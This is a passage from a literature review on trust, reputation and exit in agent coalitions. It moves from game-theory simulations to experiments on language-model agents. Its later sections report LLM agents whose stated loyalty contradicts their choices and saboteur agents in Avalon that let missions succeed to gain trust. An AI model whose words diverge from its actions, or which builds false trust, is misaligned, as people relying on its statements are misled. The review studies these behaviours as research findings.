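The simulations showed the same pattern. Cooperators had the advantage when thresholds were high, meaning they tolerated few free-riders. Agents moved often at first and less once cooperation had spread. Aktipis (2016) concludes that cooperation can evolve wherever individuals can move in response to local social conditions. *The opportunity cost of walking away in the spatial iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2019) reports that in earlier simulations with pairs, cooperators that walked away did better than both defectors and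 cooperators that ignored defection.

A fine would weaken this defence. If each of the four contributors had to pay 1 to leave and expected to play only one more round, the fine would exceed the 0.6 they could gain in a group where everyone contributed. With more rounds ahead, they could recover the fine more easily, but it would still give the free-rider some protection.

Leaving a whole group is a crude way to punish one member. When A leaves to punish D, it also leaves B and C, who have done nothing wrong. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* describes an experiment in which letting people move around a shared space did not seem to increase cooperation. The main reason was that people could not make and break each link separately, since moving away from one neighbour also changed their distance from others.

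Being free not to join can help a group cooperate. In *An outside individual option increases optimism and facilitates collaboration*, people took part in a group project that succeeded only if enough of them contributed. Groups succeeded more often, and people earned more on average, when people also had the option of working alone. Those who expected failure tended to stay out, and some people who would otherwise have been pessimistic became more hopeful about the others. An agent that joins despite having a good alternative gives its partners some reason to trust it.

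### Changing partners within a network

In *Fostering cooperation through dynamic coalition formation and partner switching*, Peleteiro, Burguillo and colleagues (2013) gave agents a more precise form of exit. They simulated 400 agents that could trade with their neighbours in a network. Each round, an agent could replace the neighbour that had given it the worst payoff and keep the rest. An agent with the lowest payoff in its neighbourhood also joined the coalition of its most successful neighbour. Coalition members shared their payoffs equally and voted on whether to trade with each other and with outsiders.

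Agents that could both form coalitions and replace neighbours earned up to 30% more than agents that could do neither, and up to 15% more than agents that could do only one. Replacing neighbours also more than halved the number of coalitions, so the coalitions were larger. When tradable resources were plentiful, even a 10% chance of replacing a neighbour in each round raised agents' gains by about 20%.

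Agents did worse when they replaced a neighbour in every round than when they switched moderately often, unless resources were so scarce that it was worth constantly searching for trading partners. This fits the finding that low penalties for withdrawal are better than none, although Peleteiro and colleagues varied how often agents could switch, not the penalty for switching.

They also introduced free-riders, which joined coalitions and then ignored the members' decisions. As the share of free-riders increased, the gains fell by 14% to 33%. Exit and expulsion usually rid a coalition of a free-rider in the end, which protected its members. But agents had no lasting identities, so the free-rider could join another coalition that had no record of its behaviour.

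### Leaving only the unreliable

Shen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Reputation-Based Voluntary Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, combine the option to exit with information about partners. Two agents that cooperate get 1 each. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets between 1 and 2, depending on the version. Otherwise, an agent that plays gets nothing. Before playing, an agent can pay a monitoring cost c to find out whether its partner will defect. If the partner will defect, the agent can refuse to play and receive a fixed exit payoff e, while the partner gets nothing.

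There are four types of agent. One type always cooperates and another always defects, both without checking their partners. The other two types give up some of their payoff to check for defectors and avoid them, but one cooperates with the remaining partners and the other exploits them.

When partners meet at random, the result depends on whether the payoff from exit, e, exceeds the payoff lost to monitoring, c. If e is less than c, only unconditional defectors remain. If e is greater than c, cooperation can persist alongside the other strategies, and the two cooperative types make up 1 − c/e of the population at equilibrium. With c = 0.4, that share is one third when e = 0.6 and 56% when e = 0.9.

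A fine for refusing a partner would reduce e. In the first case, a fine of 0.3 would lower the exit payoff from 0.6 to 0.3, below the monitoring cost, and cooperation would disappear. Penalising exit can therefore help defectors even when everyone can identify them.

Cooperation survived in some networks even when the exit payoff was lower than the cost of monitoring. Shen and colleagues simulated 40,000 agents with four neighbours each. When the temptation to defect was 1.5 and monitoring cost 0.4, everyone in a square grid defected if the exit payoff was 0.1. With an exit payoff of 0.4, cooperation persisted in a cycle. Defectors replaced unconditional cooperators, agents that avoided defectors replaced the defectors, and unconditional cooperators then returned because they saved the cost of monitoring. With an exit payoff of 0.9, unconditional defectors disappeared from the grid, but in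 a random network all four types remained and their numbers kept fluctuating.

The model leaves out the obvious strategy of exiting every time without checking. At the equilibrium with c = 0.4 and e = 0.6, every type earns 0.33 on average, while an agent that always exited would earn 0.6. A generous exit payoff can therefore make agents stop cooperating altogether, so a realistic test should include agents that always exit.

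### Can a reputation system record why an agent left?

A reputation system could penalise deserters and excuse agents that leave a free-rider, which is one reply to the case for easy exit. Shen and colleagues assume something like this in their model, where agents see each other's current strategy without error and refusing to play does not count as defection. Real observers see only that an agent has left, and that agent and its former partner may give different explanations.

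The system would first need evidence of what happened before the departure. If members confirm each delivery when it is due, A can point to D's missed deliveries, and neither can rewrite the record after they quarrel. The evidence must come from someone other than A or D, or from a process that neither controls. Otherwise the system has the same problem as a contingency contract, because the agent that knows what happened may have a reason to lie. A missed delivery is easier to prove than a lack of effort on a joint project.

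Agents also need lasting identities. Those that use the record have to distinguish an agent that left a reliable partner from one that left a known free-rider, much as Greif's Maghribi traders made a distinction for known cheats.

The record does not have to be perfect. Suppose an unexcused departure costs an agent 180 in lost reputation. If the system wrongly blames 20% of the agents that had good reason to leave, a justified departure costs 36 on average. If it also accepts 20% of false excuses, desertion costs 144. The difference of 108 still favours honest agents. In general, the difference is

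180 × (1 − share of good reasons rejected − share of false excuses accepted).

A system that believes every excuse gives deserters no penalty at all, while one that rejects every excuse treats A and a deserter alike.

The coalition can base its own rules on the same evidence. A member could leave without a fine once another had a set number of missed deliveries on record. Only members that had delivered would receive a share of any fine. D could then no longer profit by driving A out.

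Where nobody can establish the reason, the records of the agents involved still offer a clue. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that D is failing to deliver. A is steady, and in any round it leaves a partner that delivers with probability 0.02 and one that does not with probability 0.5. If A leaves D, the chance that D is at fault rises to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.74.

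If the agent that left were an opportunist that deserts even good partners 30% of the time, the chance would rise only to 0.16. So a departure should lower outsiders' trust in D much more when the agent that left has a record of staying with others.

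## Do agents that choose partners by trust end up in better coalitions?

A record of who left and why is useful only if agents use it to choose partners. To estimate the possible gain, suppose half of all agents are steady and stay with probability 0.98, while the other half are opportunists and stay with probability 0.70. If A picks three partners at random, each stays with probability 0.84, and the coalition is worth 809 to A by the subset formula. If A can identify and pick three steady partners, it is worth 976.

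Only A gains the extra 167. If all agents choose equally carefully, steady agents end up with each other and opportunists are left with other opportunists, in coalitions worth only 645 to each member. The average is then 811, hardly better than with blind choice. Choosing by trust therefore mostly affects who gets the good partners. It creates more value when a coalition needs every member, because the others' loyalty is then wasted if one opportunist defects. Under the trust product, the average rises from 593 to 642.

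A good test would therefore compare what the whole population earns with trust to what it would earn without it. Researchers have tested few of their systems this way.

### Counting trusted partners or adding up trust

In the electronic market of Vassileva and colleagues, customers get 5% off when they buy from a vendor in their own coalition. The researchers compared three ways to choose a coalition:

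- Count the members with positive trust, and join the coalition with the most.
- Add up the trust in all members, and join the coalition with the largest sum.
- Find the single most trusted agent, and join its coalition.

Each simulated market had 100 vendors and 100, 1,000 or 10,000 customers. The agents attempted a million trades, and the results are averages over 100 trials. Agents first founded many coalitions, up to 98 in the largest market, and these later merged. The table shows how many were left after the last trade.

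| Customers | Counting trusted agents | Adding up trust | Following the most trusted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 93 | 35 |

The counting rule did best, in that its customers generally collected the most in discounts and its agents moved between coalitions least. With 1,000 customers, the average agent passed through about 3 coalitions under counting, 21 when it followed its most trusted partner, and 47 when it added up trust. Breban and Vassileva rank adding up last, but the order of the other two rules is less certain, because with 10,000 customers, agents that followed their most trusted partner moved more than those that added up trust.

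Counting and adding differ so much because only adding takes failures into account. Suppose a customer has dealt with 30 vendors in coalition X. The latest deal succeeded with 10 of them and failed with 20, usually because the two sides could not agree on a price. In coalition Y, the customer has dealt with only three vendors, all successfully. If each success leaves trust of 0.2 and each failure −0.2, counting favours X by 10 to 3, while adding favours Y by 0.6 to −2.

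X is the better choice in this market because the customer loses nothing when a negotiation fails, and X has ten vendors that will probably sell to it at a discount. Extra members can never lower a count, so large coalitions keep growing. An agent that adds up trust and joins a large coalition keeps meeting vendors whose prices don't suit it, and its total may fall until it leaves. Following one partner is also unstable, because the latest deal has half the weight in these trust values. One failure lowers a favourite's trust value from nearly 0.2 to about 0, and the agent then follows its next favourite.

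Counting only the trusted members of a coalition would be a poor rule if distrusted members could do damage. For example, if any one vendor could ruin the coalition, it would be reckless to join twenty doubtful vendors to reach ten good ones.

The success of counting is also weak evidence that trust helps. Once everybody belongs to the same coalition, every purchase earns the discount, which amounts to a general price cut of 5%. Agents could have reached the same result without trust, by joining the largest coalition. The simulation recorded what customers saved, but not whether vendors sold more in return. Vassileva and colleagues ran no version without trust, explaining that no earlier mechanism was directly comparable.

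Agents could leave a coalition for free, so the results favored rules that made them move often. With 1,000 customers, a fee of 1 per move would have cost the average agent about 3 under the counting rule and 47 under the adding rule.

Agents in the largest market also had little experience of each other on which to base trust. There were a million customer-vendor pairs and a million attempted trades, so each pair averaged one attempted trade. That may be why coalitions in that market had hardly begun to merge when agents added up trust.

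### Trust in whoever does the work

Blankenburg and colleagues designed a system for agents that do jobs for each other. It discounts the value of each job by trust in the agent that would perform it:

expected worth of a job = trust in the worker × value if the job succeeds − the worker's cost.

Suppose A wants a job done that is worth 500 to it. B would do it at a cost of 150 and C at a cost of 50. If A ignored reliability, it would choose C, for an apparent gain of 450 rather than 350. But if A trusts B at 0.9 and C at 0.6, the expected gain is 0.9 × 500 − 150 = 300 with B and 0.6 × 500 − 50 = 250 with C. A should therefore choose B, which raises the expected gain by 50. The cost is not multiplied by trust because the worker bears it even if the job fails.

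Trust in this system combines an agent's own experience with reports from other agents. The agents calculate the expected value of every possible coalition, choose the coalition structure with the highest total, and divide each coalition's gains using a rule called the kernel.

The kernel balances the threats that members can make against each other. Agent i's surplus over agent k is the most that a coalition including i but not k could earn beyond what its members now receive in total. A division is in the kernel if, for every two members of the same coalition, either their surpluses over each other are equal or the one with the smaller surplus gets only what it could earn alone.

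In Airiau's example, three agents earn 105 together, and the kernel gives agents 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 45, 35 and 25. Agents 1 and 2 therefore receive 80 between them but could earn 90 as a pair. Agents 1 and 3 receive 70 and could earn 80, while agents 2 and 3 receive 60 and could earn 70. Every pair could gain 10 by leaving, so no agent has a stronger threat than another.

Blankenburg and colleagues chose the kernel because, unlike the core, it always exists. This example has a kernel but no core. However, the kernel does not stop groups from leaving. All three pairs still have a reason to leave, and the division only makes their reasons equally strong.

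Trust affects both how much an agent receives and whether it is included in a coalition. Suppose doubts about agent 3 lower the expected value of every coalition that includes it by 9. The trio's value falls from 105 to 96, and the kernel gives agents 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 45, 35 and 16. Agent 3 bears the entire loss, since it would otherwise have received 25. If the doubts lower the value by more than 15, the trio is worth less than the 90 that agents 1 and 2 can earn as a pair, and the system leaves agent 3 out.

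### Sealed reports and a chain of payments

These calculations need honest information about what each job is worth, what it costs, and how well each agent has performed in the past. An agent that hears the others' figures before giving its own can adjust its report to get a larger share. The system prevents this in three steps:

1. Every agent sends its report to all the others in encrypted form.
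2. Every agent confirms that it has received all the reports.
3. Once all the confirmations have arrived, the agents send each other the keys.

Without the confirmations, C could exchange keys with B, read B's report, and only then decide what to tell A. An agent can still refuse to send its key after reading the other reports, but it can no longer change what it sent.

The sealed exchange stops agents from fitting their lies to other agents' reports before a coalition forms, but they can still leave the coalition or fail to deliver afterwards. Blankenburg and colleagues argue that an agent that knows nothing about the others' values cannot work out which lie would benefit it. This is convincing for a single game between strangers, but agents that read each other's reports over many games may learn what to expect. Some lies also require little knowledge. If B and C compete for the same jobs,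 B has an obvious reason to give C a bad rating.

After the agents agree on a division, some of them owe money to others. The system collects it before any work begins, through a chain in which each agent pays before it gets paid. Suppose the agreement entitles A, B and C to 300, 200 and 100, while the work itself will bring them 100, 250 and 250. A should then receive 200, B should pay 50 and C should pay 150. The chain runs as follows:

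1. C sends B a locked digital payment of 150. B can check the amount but cannot spend it.
2. B pays A 200.
3. A tells C that the money has arrived.
4. C sends B the key to the 150, and work begins.

The chain is meant to stop agents from failing to pay, which is a form of non-delivery, and from leaving while payments are under way. In longer chains, an agent that underpays has the shortfall and a penalty deducted from the next payment it receives, so no court or other authority has to step in.

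However, B, which is near the end of the chain, could still profit by underpaying A. If B does so, A tells C, and C keeps the key. But in the published protocol, the agents start work even after C announces that it has withheld the key, so B could pay A nothing, give up the 150, and come out 50 ahead. Cancelling the work would deter B, as long as B gains more than 50 from the coalition.

Paying first also shifts the temptation to defect from the payer to the worker, which could keep the money and do nothing. Only trust protects against this, since a worker that fails will have a lower rating in the next game.

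### What 200 games showed

Blankenburg and colleagues tested the system with six agents and coalitions of at most three. Each agent wanted one job done per game, with values and costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each had a fixed reliability that the others had to learn. After about 167 games, the agents were choosing the best coalition structure. Their payoffs took until about game 200 to settle because the kernel is sensitive to small errors in trust. Until then, payoffs sometimes jumped far from their correct values.

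This is slow for such a small group. Six agents can be divided into coalitions of at most three in only 166 ways, and because the agents pooled their ratings, they had only six reliabilities to learn. Blankenburg and colleagues consider the speed reasonable because the jobs changed in every game.

Their statistical test adds no support for their claim that the system reaches the optimum. They took ten samples of 200 games and used analysis of variance, which checks whether the averages of several groups differ. They found no significant difference (p = 0.55 for the payoffs and p = 0.18 for the value of the coalition structures) and treat this as confirmation. But failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, especially with so few samples. The test also appears to compare the samples with each other, not with the optimum, so it would not have detected a shortfall that was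 the same in all ten samples.

The better evidence is the curve of results over time, which does approach the optimum. It shows that agents can learn fixed reliabilities and use them, but not how much they gained by doing so. Measuring that gain would require another run in which the agents believed every promise. In the example with B and C, trust was worth 50 on a job worth 500, but it would have added nothing if C had been as reliable as B.

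### Clans and the wish to help

Griffiths and Luck had agents use trust to form clans, groups whose members trust each other and have similar aims. An agent tries to form a clan when it often fails to find helpers, when many of its plans need help, when it knows too little about others, or when agreed projects often fail. It invites the agents it trusts most, whatever their skills, and tells them which goals it pursues most often. The invited agents accept if they expect enough benefit.

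Clan members recommend capable agents to each other, but they do not exchange trust values, because a value of 0.8 may mean something different to each agent. They also acquire a "kinship" motive, which makes helping another member rewarding in itself. An agent weighs this reward against its other aims when it decides whether to accept a request or keep a commitment. It leaves the clan if the benefits stop or it comes to distrust the other members.

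The simulations compared agents without clans to agents in clans with a weak, medium or strong kinship motive, and counted successful and failed joint projects. With a strong motive, agents completed many more projects than without clans, and fewer of their projects failed. With a weak motive, they completed fewer than without clans. Griffiths and Luck attribute this to the time agents spent managing their clans instead of acting. The weak motive also reduced failures slightly, but only because agents attempted fewer projects.

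All the clans chose members by the same trust rule, but some did much better than agents without clans and others did worse. The difference came from how strongly kinship motivated members to help, which the designers set. The agents without clans also used trust to choose helpers for each project, so the comparison tests the effect of lasting groups rather than trust. Giving the same kinship motive to clans with randomly chosen members could show whether choosing members by trust matters.

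### Losing faith in a leader

In Nardin and Sichman's model, trust determines when agents leave a coalition instead of whom they join. As Rosset, Nardin and Sichman describe it in *Use of High Performance Computing in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, agents on a grid play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

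An independent agent either copies its neighbours' behaviour, copies it with some probability, or acts at random. If it earns less than all its neighbours, it joins the most successful one, which becomes the leader of a new coalition if it did not already belong to one. Members cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. The leader taxes the members' earnings, at a rate that earlier experiments varied from 0% to 100%, and the members split the rest equally.

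Each member has a trust value for its leader. The value rises if the member earns the most in its neighbourhood and falls otherwise. When it drops below a threshold, the member leaves.

This trust measures satisfaction more than reliability. With a tax of 25%, a leader earns more than any member as soon as it has four members. The members next to it then lose trust in every round, even if the leader has done nothing wrong. The trust value mainly makes members leave after several disappointing rounds instead of after the first.

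Nardin and Sichman report in *A Study of the Influence of Trust in Coalition Formation* that trust significantly influenced the coalitions "in some cases". According to Rosset and colleagues, trust mattered when the agents were fully heterogeneous, tolerated little loss of trust, and changed their trust quickly. In those settings members have the least patience, so trust had an effect mainly when it made agents quick to leave.

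Trust can influence coalitions without improving them. On a grid where each agent has four neighbours, agents earn an average of 12 each per round if they all belong to one coalition, because they all cooperate. If every neighbour belongs to a different coalition, they all defect and earn 4. An agent that leaves its coalition can therefore replace cooperation with mutual defection, so a trust rule that makes agents leave sooner may lower total earnings. Leaving helps the population only if it lets a better coalition grow.

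### Finding like-minded buyers

*Trust as the Basis of Coalition Formation in Electronic Marketplaces* (Walter, 2011) provides the clearest comparison between choosing partners by trust and choosing them blindly. Its agents buy in groups to get a better deal. Each agent has one of several tastes, and whoever starts a group decides what the group buys. A member gets a payoff of 1 if the purchase matches its taste and 0 otherwise.

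Agents begin with no trust in anyone. After a purchase, an agent compares its result with that of each neighbour in its group and updates its trust in that neighbour by the fading-memory rule, with d = 0.8. The experience counts as 1 if both got 1 and as 0 if only one did. If both got 0, trust stays the same, because they may or may not share a taste.

Five successful purchases together raise trust from 0 to 0.67, and ten raise it to 0.89.

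An agent judges a stranger by its neighbours' opinions. It weights each opinion by how far it trusts that neighbour, then multiplies the result by 0.8 because second-hand trust is weaker. Suppose A trusts B at 0.9 and C at 0.1. If B scores D at 1 and C scores D at 0, A's score for D is 0.8 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 0.72.

The scores can rank strangers, but they are not probabilities. The weights always add up to 1, so an agent that trusts two neighbours at 0.1 each gives their opinions as much weight as if it trusted both at 0.9.

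If an agent sees a group whose founder it trusts, it joins that group. Otherwise it joins a random group with probability 0.8 and starts its own with probability 0.2. Without any trust, an agent's expected value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 when the population has two tastes, and 0.28 when it has ten.

Walter simulated 500 agents for 300 steps and averaged the results of 100 runs. Agents that used trust came close to the maximum score of 1 with either two or ten tastes, although they took longer to learn when there were more tastes. But with two tastes and fewer than about five neighbours on average, some agents had no like-minded neighbour to learn from and kept choosing blindly.

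Trust therefore raised the average from 0.6 to nearly 1, and the whole population gained, because agents with different tastes do not compete for the same partners. But agents could have done even better without trust by starting their own groups. An agent that does this gets 1 at every step, because founding a group costs nothing and a group of one pays the same price as a group of a hundred. Walter acknowledges this and suggests adding a cost for founders and a minimum group size. Either change would make trust more useful, but the published results include neither.

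Second-hand trust is also easy to justify here, because if A shares B's taste and B shares D's, then A shares D's. Reliability is harder to infer this way. D may have been loyal to B because B was valuable to D, and may still desert A. Griffiths and Luck make the same point about their clans, where A may trust B and B may trust C without A having reason to trust C.

### Sorting without deterrence

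Trust worked in all five systems by helping agents find suitable partners or leave unsuitable ones, but it did not give those partners a reason to behave better. Customers could not change which vendors suited them, Blankenburg and colleagues fixed each worker's reliability in advance, and the tastes of Walter's buyers stayed the same. The clan members became more helpful, but only because their designers gave them a new motive. In a market of self-interested agents, a worker might try harder to avoid losing future jobs over a bad rating, but none of the simulations could have shown this benefit.

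They also did not count what agents save by checking on each other less. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) treats this saving as the core of trust, and defines a trusting agent as one that monitors a partner less once the partner has been cooperative enough. It analyses two-player games, not coalitions. Trusting strategies allowed more cooperation when monitoring used a lot of resources and the temptation to defect was high. A member of a larger coalition has more partners to check, so it might save more, but checking less would also give more partners a chance to cheat unnoticed.

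The largest gap in the evidence concerns agents leaving coalitions. None of the five systems lowered trust in an agent just because it left a coalition, and none varied how much an agent lost by leaving. Ghaffarizadeh and Allan's 2013 simulations did lower trust after a departure, but they included no version without that rule for comparison.

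## Do agents built on language models hold a departure against each other?

An agent built on a language model has no formula for trust unless its designers supply one. It reads a description of the situation and a record of what other agents have done, and its written reply determines its choice. Researchers therefore have to run experiments to learn how it reacts when a partner leaves.

An agent may say it trusts a deserter less but still work with the deserter. It may also refuse to work with the deserter without expecting that others might refuse to work with it if it left. Reputation holds a coalition together only if agents expect to be refused after leaving and stay for that reason.

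In the experiment that comes closest to testing this so far, agents did not punish others for leaving. Agents do shun partners that mistreat them or fail to deliver. In some games the prospect of a bad reputation also makes them deliver more, but none of the experiments shows that it makes them stay in a coalition.

### Deserters went unpunished

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three of Anthropic's Claude models. The experiment on leaving used the OpenAI models. Twelve agents formed three groups of four, with one group rich, one poor and one in between. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. Each agent kept a log of what it had given and received. It then got an offer to change groups for free and keep its wealth.

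Agents accepted few of the 2,304 offers. Those on eight of the models accepted none, and those on six others accepted at most 10%. Even in the poorest group, no more than 8% moved to a richer group, and most of the reasons agents gave were about belonging to a group that had returned their support. More agents moved when the richest other group invited them, including every agent on GPT-4o mini and 93% on GPT-4o, but at most 3% did so on six stronger models.

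Chen also tested how agents treated a peer that had moved, and no model's agents punished it for leaving. Moving still put an agent at a disadvantage, because agents on eleven models gave an established member about nine points and a newcomer about one. This resembles the dues imposed on newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model, since Chen attributes the gap to the newcomer's lack of a record and not to hostility.

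The agents may not have minded departures because, under the game's rules, a deserter abandoned no joint project. In the running example, by contrast, A loses 398 when B leaves. Chen also concludes that these agents judge strangers by their group label and known individuals by how generous they have been. Moving to another group changes an agent's label but not its record of generosity.

The same agents did hold mistreatment against each other. In another of Chen's experiments, a script made two named members of an agent's own group target it for five rounds while the rest went along. On fourteen of the fifteen models, when the victim then divided ten points between a persecutor and an uninvolved outsider, it gave the persecutor almost none. On the stronger models, victims still did this fifteen rounds later, even if the persecutors had apologised or returned the points.

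However, the rest of the group could win the victim back by publicly reprimanding the persecutors. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment, victims running on GPT-5.6 Terra favoured their own group by 2.3 points if nobody had done anything, 6.9 if the persecutors had returned the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the group had reprimanded them. If D fails A, then B and C may be able to keep A in the coalition by criticising D.

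### Words, scores and choices

Agents' statements about loyalty are a poor guide to their behavior. Chen had an outside group attack an agent's group while a neutral third group was available. Agents on GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra never said they would leave, but all of them left when Chen let them do so by giving up three of their ten points. After moving, 79% to 89% of agents on three models said they preferred their old group while their points went to the new one.

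Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, linked agents' stated opinions to their choices more directly. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Some had instructions to care about the group, and others to look after themselves. After each meeting, an agent described its partner in words, scored it from −1 to 1, and decided whether to keep it as a contact. Agents could also gossip about each other.

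Agents that cooperated got higher scores and formed tight clusters, while those with low scores became isolated. In the last five rounds, agents cooperated 93% of the time with the full system and 9% without it. Removing only the gossip lowered cooperation to 90%, so direct experience mattered far more than gossip. In a second game, about saving energy, some 90% of the gossip was positive. The agents in Sarker and colleagues' experiment were similarly reluctant to report bad behaviour.

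With gossip but no scores, agents cooperated 46% of the time, and results varied widely between runs. The paper's text gives this figure as below 20%, which does not match its results for any of its three games.

Agents' willingness to exclude a member may also depend on when the exclusion takes effect. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents sharing a resource voted on laws, some of which removed a member. Laws that removed a member got less approval than similar harmless ones, but postponing the removal erased 84% of the difference. For example, if a harmless law had 80% approval and an immediate removal 30%, a postponed removal would have 72%. The ballot summary mentioned the removal, so the agents had not overlooked it.

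### Does the prospect of exclusion make agents deliver?

The agents in the experiment by Ren and colleagues may have cooperated to keep their contacts. But after each meeting they also had to write down how others probably saw them, and that alone may have changed their behaviour. The researchers did not test a version in which agents scored each other but could not drop contacts.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of deterrence. Its agents, built on eight models, met in random pairs, and no pair met twice. One agent in each pair, the donor, could give up something to provide its partner with a larger benefit, or defect by refusing. In one version, only the two partners knew what had happened, while in the other the recipient also posted a public message about the donor.

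Without these messages, agents on six of the models never gave anything, and agents on the other two gave 8% and 36% of the time. With them, agents gave 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Each agent made only four decisions as a donor, so the experiment shows more about how agents respond to a promised future than about how cooperation develops over a long period.

Zhu and colleagues also varied whether a good reputation was worth having. When the game had a known end, self-interested agents should always refuse to give. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, mostly refused, even with public messages. With no known end, they gave more often when their instructions put more weight on future rewards, as the deterrence condition for reputation predicts. Some chat models, which answer more directly, gave even when they could expect nothing in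 return, so their generosity is not evidence of deterrence.

The messages also led to exclusion. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never gave, the others gave to it less and less as they gained experience of it. When agents could send only a 1 or a 0, with no agreed meaning, cooperation dropped sharply. Even with an agreed meaning, several models did worse than with full messages. Part of the benefit may therefore come from agents telling each other how they ought to behave, as well as from the facts they pass on.

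Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found a much weaker effect when agents saw records instead of messages. They tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Agents changed partners every round and could see what their partner had done in the previous three rounds. The game continued after each round with probability 0.8. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, but loses 1 per round if every later partner defects in response. The expected loss is 0.8 × 1/(1 − 0.8) = 4, so a consistent threat of punishment should have been enough to deter defection.

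| Experiment | What agents could learn about a partner | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Their own scores and others' gossip | 9% | 93% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Public messages from earlier recipients | 0% to 36% | 60% to 100% |
| Tewolde and colleagues | The partner's last three rounds | 7% | 32% |

The first two rows show how often agents cooperated. The last shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that they achieved, averaged over the four games. Adding the records of the partner's earlier partners reduced this share from 32% to 23%, although this information could have helped agents tell a defector from an agent that had justifiably punished one.

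Agents in this experiment punished bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they did not reward good records, and cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Partners without a history appeared mainly in the first round, so the difference may partly reflect a decline in cooperation over time. Either way, an agent has little reason to protect its record if it gains so little from a good one.

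Tewolde and colleagues also found that reputation worked better when the game was less likely to continue, which is the opposite of what deterrence predicts and of what Zhu and colleagues found. Tewolde's group ran each combination of models only three times, but the conflicting results suggest that agents do not reliably work out the value of a reputation from a list of actions alone.

Agents did better with contracts than with records. When they could propose and vote on payments that depended on each other's actions, they achieved 80% of the possible gain. A fine for leaving a coalition is one such payment.

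### Games that reward betrayal

In alliance games, agents can break their promises to each other, but the rules often make betrayal necessary or assign it to certain players.

Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had five GPT-5.1 agents play 50 games of Avalon with memories of earlier games. Three players try to complete missions, while the other two secretly try to sabotage them. A leader proposes each team and the players vote on it. After 20 games, Ellawela ranked the players by how often the others had called them trustworthy, reliable or something similar. In the remaining games, the top two got 150 places on approved teams and the bottom two got 103.

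This suggests exclusion based on reputation, though it compares only four players. The game also assigned roles at random each time, so an agent's sabotage in one game was no evidence that it would be a saboteur in the next. Some agents noticed this and warned the others against relying on past games. A bad reputation also could not deter sabotage, because sabotage was part of the assigned role. Reputation did give saboteurs a reason to wait. When agents had more time to reason, saboteurs let early missions succeed in 9 of 12 games, presumably to gain trust, compared with 27 of 76 games with little reasoning.

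In So Long Sucker, a four-player game that John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950, a player can win only by eventually betraying its allies. The post *So Long Sucker* describes 162 games among four models in January 2026. Gemini 3 Flash won 9% of the short games and 90% of the long ones, while GPT-OSS 120B fell from 67% to 10%. A follow-up, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, counts 146 games among the models and reports that Gemini won 70% of the complex ones, so the exact figures are doubtful. It also reports that people won 88.4% of their games against the models. These results show who profits from betrayal, but not whether the victims later avoid the traitor.

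Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in private and may break them, would be a better test because betrayal is optional. But *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) measures how well models play, comparing their scores after each played France 20 times against six copies of a smaller model. These scores don't show whether agents hold a betrayal against each other, because a model could score well if its allies forgave its betrayals or if it never betrayed them.

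In a transcript from *Agent Island* (2026), an elimination contest, one player reviewed its pacts before voting and decided to protect the ally that had kept its word most consistently. This is a single example, and the player also had other reasons for its vote.

### How much depends on the model and the prompt

Differences between models are often larger than the effects under study. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), none of twelve models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma at a rate in the human range of 20% to 50%. Each cooperated either far more often or never. Models also differ in how they respond to betrayal. According to 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say*, Anthropic's model was the most forgiving in one tournament, followed by OpenAI's.

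Some models seem to cooperate out of habit, and a threat of exclusion can have little effect on agents that would cooperate anyway. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared agents that kept the same partner with agents whose partners changed. People cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner, whose goodwill they could lose. Most of the small open models cooperated at least as much when partners changed. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), agents contributed to a shared target alongside scripted partners that made every contribution a loss, and no model stopped contributing altogether.

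The wording of the prompt matters too, especially for weaker models. In Chen's experiments, ten rounds of shared history made agents running on GPT-4.1 mini favour their own group by 3.77 points more, but the effect disappeared when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose. In the nine strongest models, history had a clear effect under all four wordings.

Giving agents a complete record of departures may also produce less cooperation than giving them a short one. *The Memory Curse* (2026), which varied the visible history from 0 to 80 rounds on seven models, reports that longer histories weakened agents' intention to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues likewise found that reputation worked better when agents saw fewer past rounds.

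### Agents that learn from rewards

Agents trained by reinforcement learning start without habits from human text and adjust their behaviour to the rewards they receive. Direct comparisons with language models are rare. Tewolde and colleagues point out that designers have to build a learning agent for a particular set of rules, which makes the same agent hard to use in a different game.

In the benchmark with twelve models, a simple learner that favours actions that have scored well cooperated in 42% of rounds of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. That is within the human range, while every language model fell outside it. The learner resembled people less in a public goods game, where human contributions usually decline over time. Its contributions fell by only 3 percentage points, while those of a rule-based agent that matched others' contributions fell from 48% to 7%.

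*Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which agents that learned when to change partners formed more stable cooperative groups than agents with fixed strategies.

### The missing combination

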